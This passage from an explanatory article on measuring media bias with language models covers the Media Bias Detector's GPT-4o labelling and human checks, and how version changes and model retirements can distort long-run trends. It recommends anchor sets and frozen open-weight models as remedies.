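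Keeping the original labels shows how the news has changed by the standards of the year the series began, while updating them shows how much bias readers would have seen at each point. Both are legitimate, but a series that switches between them without notice combines changes in the news with changes in how readers judge it. Any new labellers should have a similar mix of political views to the original ones.

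### The Media Bias Detector

The Media Bias Detector, a project led by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, faces these problems on a large scale. It collects the most prominent articles from news websites five times a day and has a language model label them. It began with ten publishers and now covers 21. In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) released data on more than 140,000 articles from 2024.

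GPT-4o assesses each article without knowing who published it. It writes a short analysis, then scores political lean from −5 (favourable to Democrats) to 5 (favourable to Republicans). It scores tone the same way, from negative to positive. The project doesn't score articles for bias, because that would require knowing what an unbiased article would contain. Haider and colleagues argue that readers who disagree about what that is may still agree on which party an article favours.

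Human checks on a model's labels can miss changes between versions. In *Media Bias Detector*, Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025) describe weekly reviews in which people read GPT-4o's answers and judged whether they were sound. They preferred this to having people label articles independently, because reasonable readers often disagree. Such reviews are good for catching obvious mistakes, but a reviewer who sees a score of 3 may accept it and might equally have accepted a 2. A new version could therefore shift every score by a point and still pass.

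By 2026 the project was checking a random sample every day, and Haider and colleagues had added an independent test in which three doctoral students in communication scored 50 articles for lean and tone. GPT-4o agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another. For lean, the average correlation was 0.76 among the students and 0.80 between the students and GPT-4o. For tone, the figures were 0.77 and 0.79.

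This correlation is good evidence that GPT-4o can rank articles by lean, but a correlation would not reveal the change if a replacement model scored nearly every article one point further towards the Republicans. All 21 publishers would then seem to have moved right when the model was replaced. The average difference between the two models' scores on the same articles would reveal the shift.

Haider and colleagues also ran the same prompt five times on each of 50 articles. The lean score was identical in all five runs for 35 of them, and scores for the rest were almost always less than a point from their average. A few one-point changes in either direction between GPT-4o and its successor would therefore be no more than GPT-4o's normal variation between runs, but a consistent shift in one direction would exceed it.

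The project's comparisons between publishers are more reliable than its trends. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's scores for lean may be biased, but point out that differences between articles about the same event are still informative. That is reasonable if one model scored all the articles, but even the differences can change when the model version does. In the Wikipedia experiment, the gap between recall and the false positive rate with the brief rules was about 12 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 30 for Haiku 4.5. If the share of biased text were 10 percentage points higher in one newspaper than in another, the measured difference would be 1.2 points with the older model and 3 with the newer one, so the newspapers would seem to drift apart when the model was updated.

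Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o tends to associate climate change with Democrats and immigration with Republicans, whatever the article argues, and they warn that these associations may shift over time. Haider and colleagues found that Breitbart covers immigration policy far more than CNN or The Guardian does. If the next model associated immigration less strongly with Republicans, Breitbart would appear to have become more moderate even if its coverage had not changed.

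In September 2026, Haider and colleagues warned that their models might become unavailable, that switching models would affect the consistency of the data, and that better models might require them to relabel past articles. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models they had used, on 14 January 2027. If the project still depends on them, it has until then to run them alongside a replacement. The 50 articles the students scored would be a useful start for an anchor set, but the set would need several hundred more articles to measure changes by topic.

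### Frozen models and newer ones

Many of the models used in published research on bias judgements are no longer available or soon won't be. The table shows their status on the companies' own platforms in early December 2026.

| Model | Studies that used it | Status | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Ahamed and colleagues | Retired April 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fasching and Lelkes | Retired October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
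| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ahamed and colleagues; Kennedy and colleagues; Anthropic | Retired November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ahamed and colleagues; *Clash of Languages* | Active | None yet; the newest Haiku is 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *Poli-Bias* (as judge) | Retires January 2027 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | Haider and colleagues; Baumann and colleagues; Fasching and Lelkes | Shuts down January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
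| GPT-4.1 | Graham and colleagues | Shuts down January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-5 | Kennedy and colleagues; Banik and colleagues; Anthropic | Shuts down 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-5 mini | *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* | Shuts down 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic | Past users only | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or 3.8 Flash |

None of these studies tested the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon. *BAIT* came closer by testing Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, but on a different task. Published error rates can therefore help researchers learn what can go wrong, but they are a poor substitute for testing the model a researcher plans to use.

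Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Until then, researchers cannot use the preserved weights to rerun old experiments.

Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can download the weights and keep them. No company can then switch them to a different version under the same name or withdraw the model, and other researchers can repeat the work. Researchers must also keep the software and settings, since changes to these can alter some verdicts.

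For a long series, this stability can matter more than accuracy. In the invented example, a model that kept a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% would shrink every real change in prevalence by 40%, because the gap between the two rates is 60 points. But it would not show a rise or fall when the true prevalence was constant. A newer model with rates of 85% and 5% would shrink real changes by only 20%, as long as the provider did not change it.

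A frozen model's error rates can still change because the texts it checks change. A model that finished training in 2024 may miss an insult coined in 2026, or wrongly flag the name of a new political movement because it resembles an older slur. A frozen model therefore needs regular tests on recent human-labelled texts, just as a commercial model does.

How much accuracy a researcher gives up depends on the task. The small open models that Horych and colleagues combined detected loaded wording well enough for many purposes, but Ministral 3 did no better than chance at identifying the political lean of whole articles. Freezing a model that can't do the task would keep its results consistent over time, but they would still be meaningless.

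Researchers with enough money can run a frozen open model on every article to measure the trend in bias and the best current model on a random sample to check the level. If the two models disagree about whether bias is rising, researchers can have people label part of that sample to see which model has drifted from the reference standard. If they can afford only one model, a frozen model that performs adequately is the better choice for a series meant to last ten years. A single survey of this month's news has no earlier results to match, so researchers can use whichever model does best on the anchor set.
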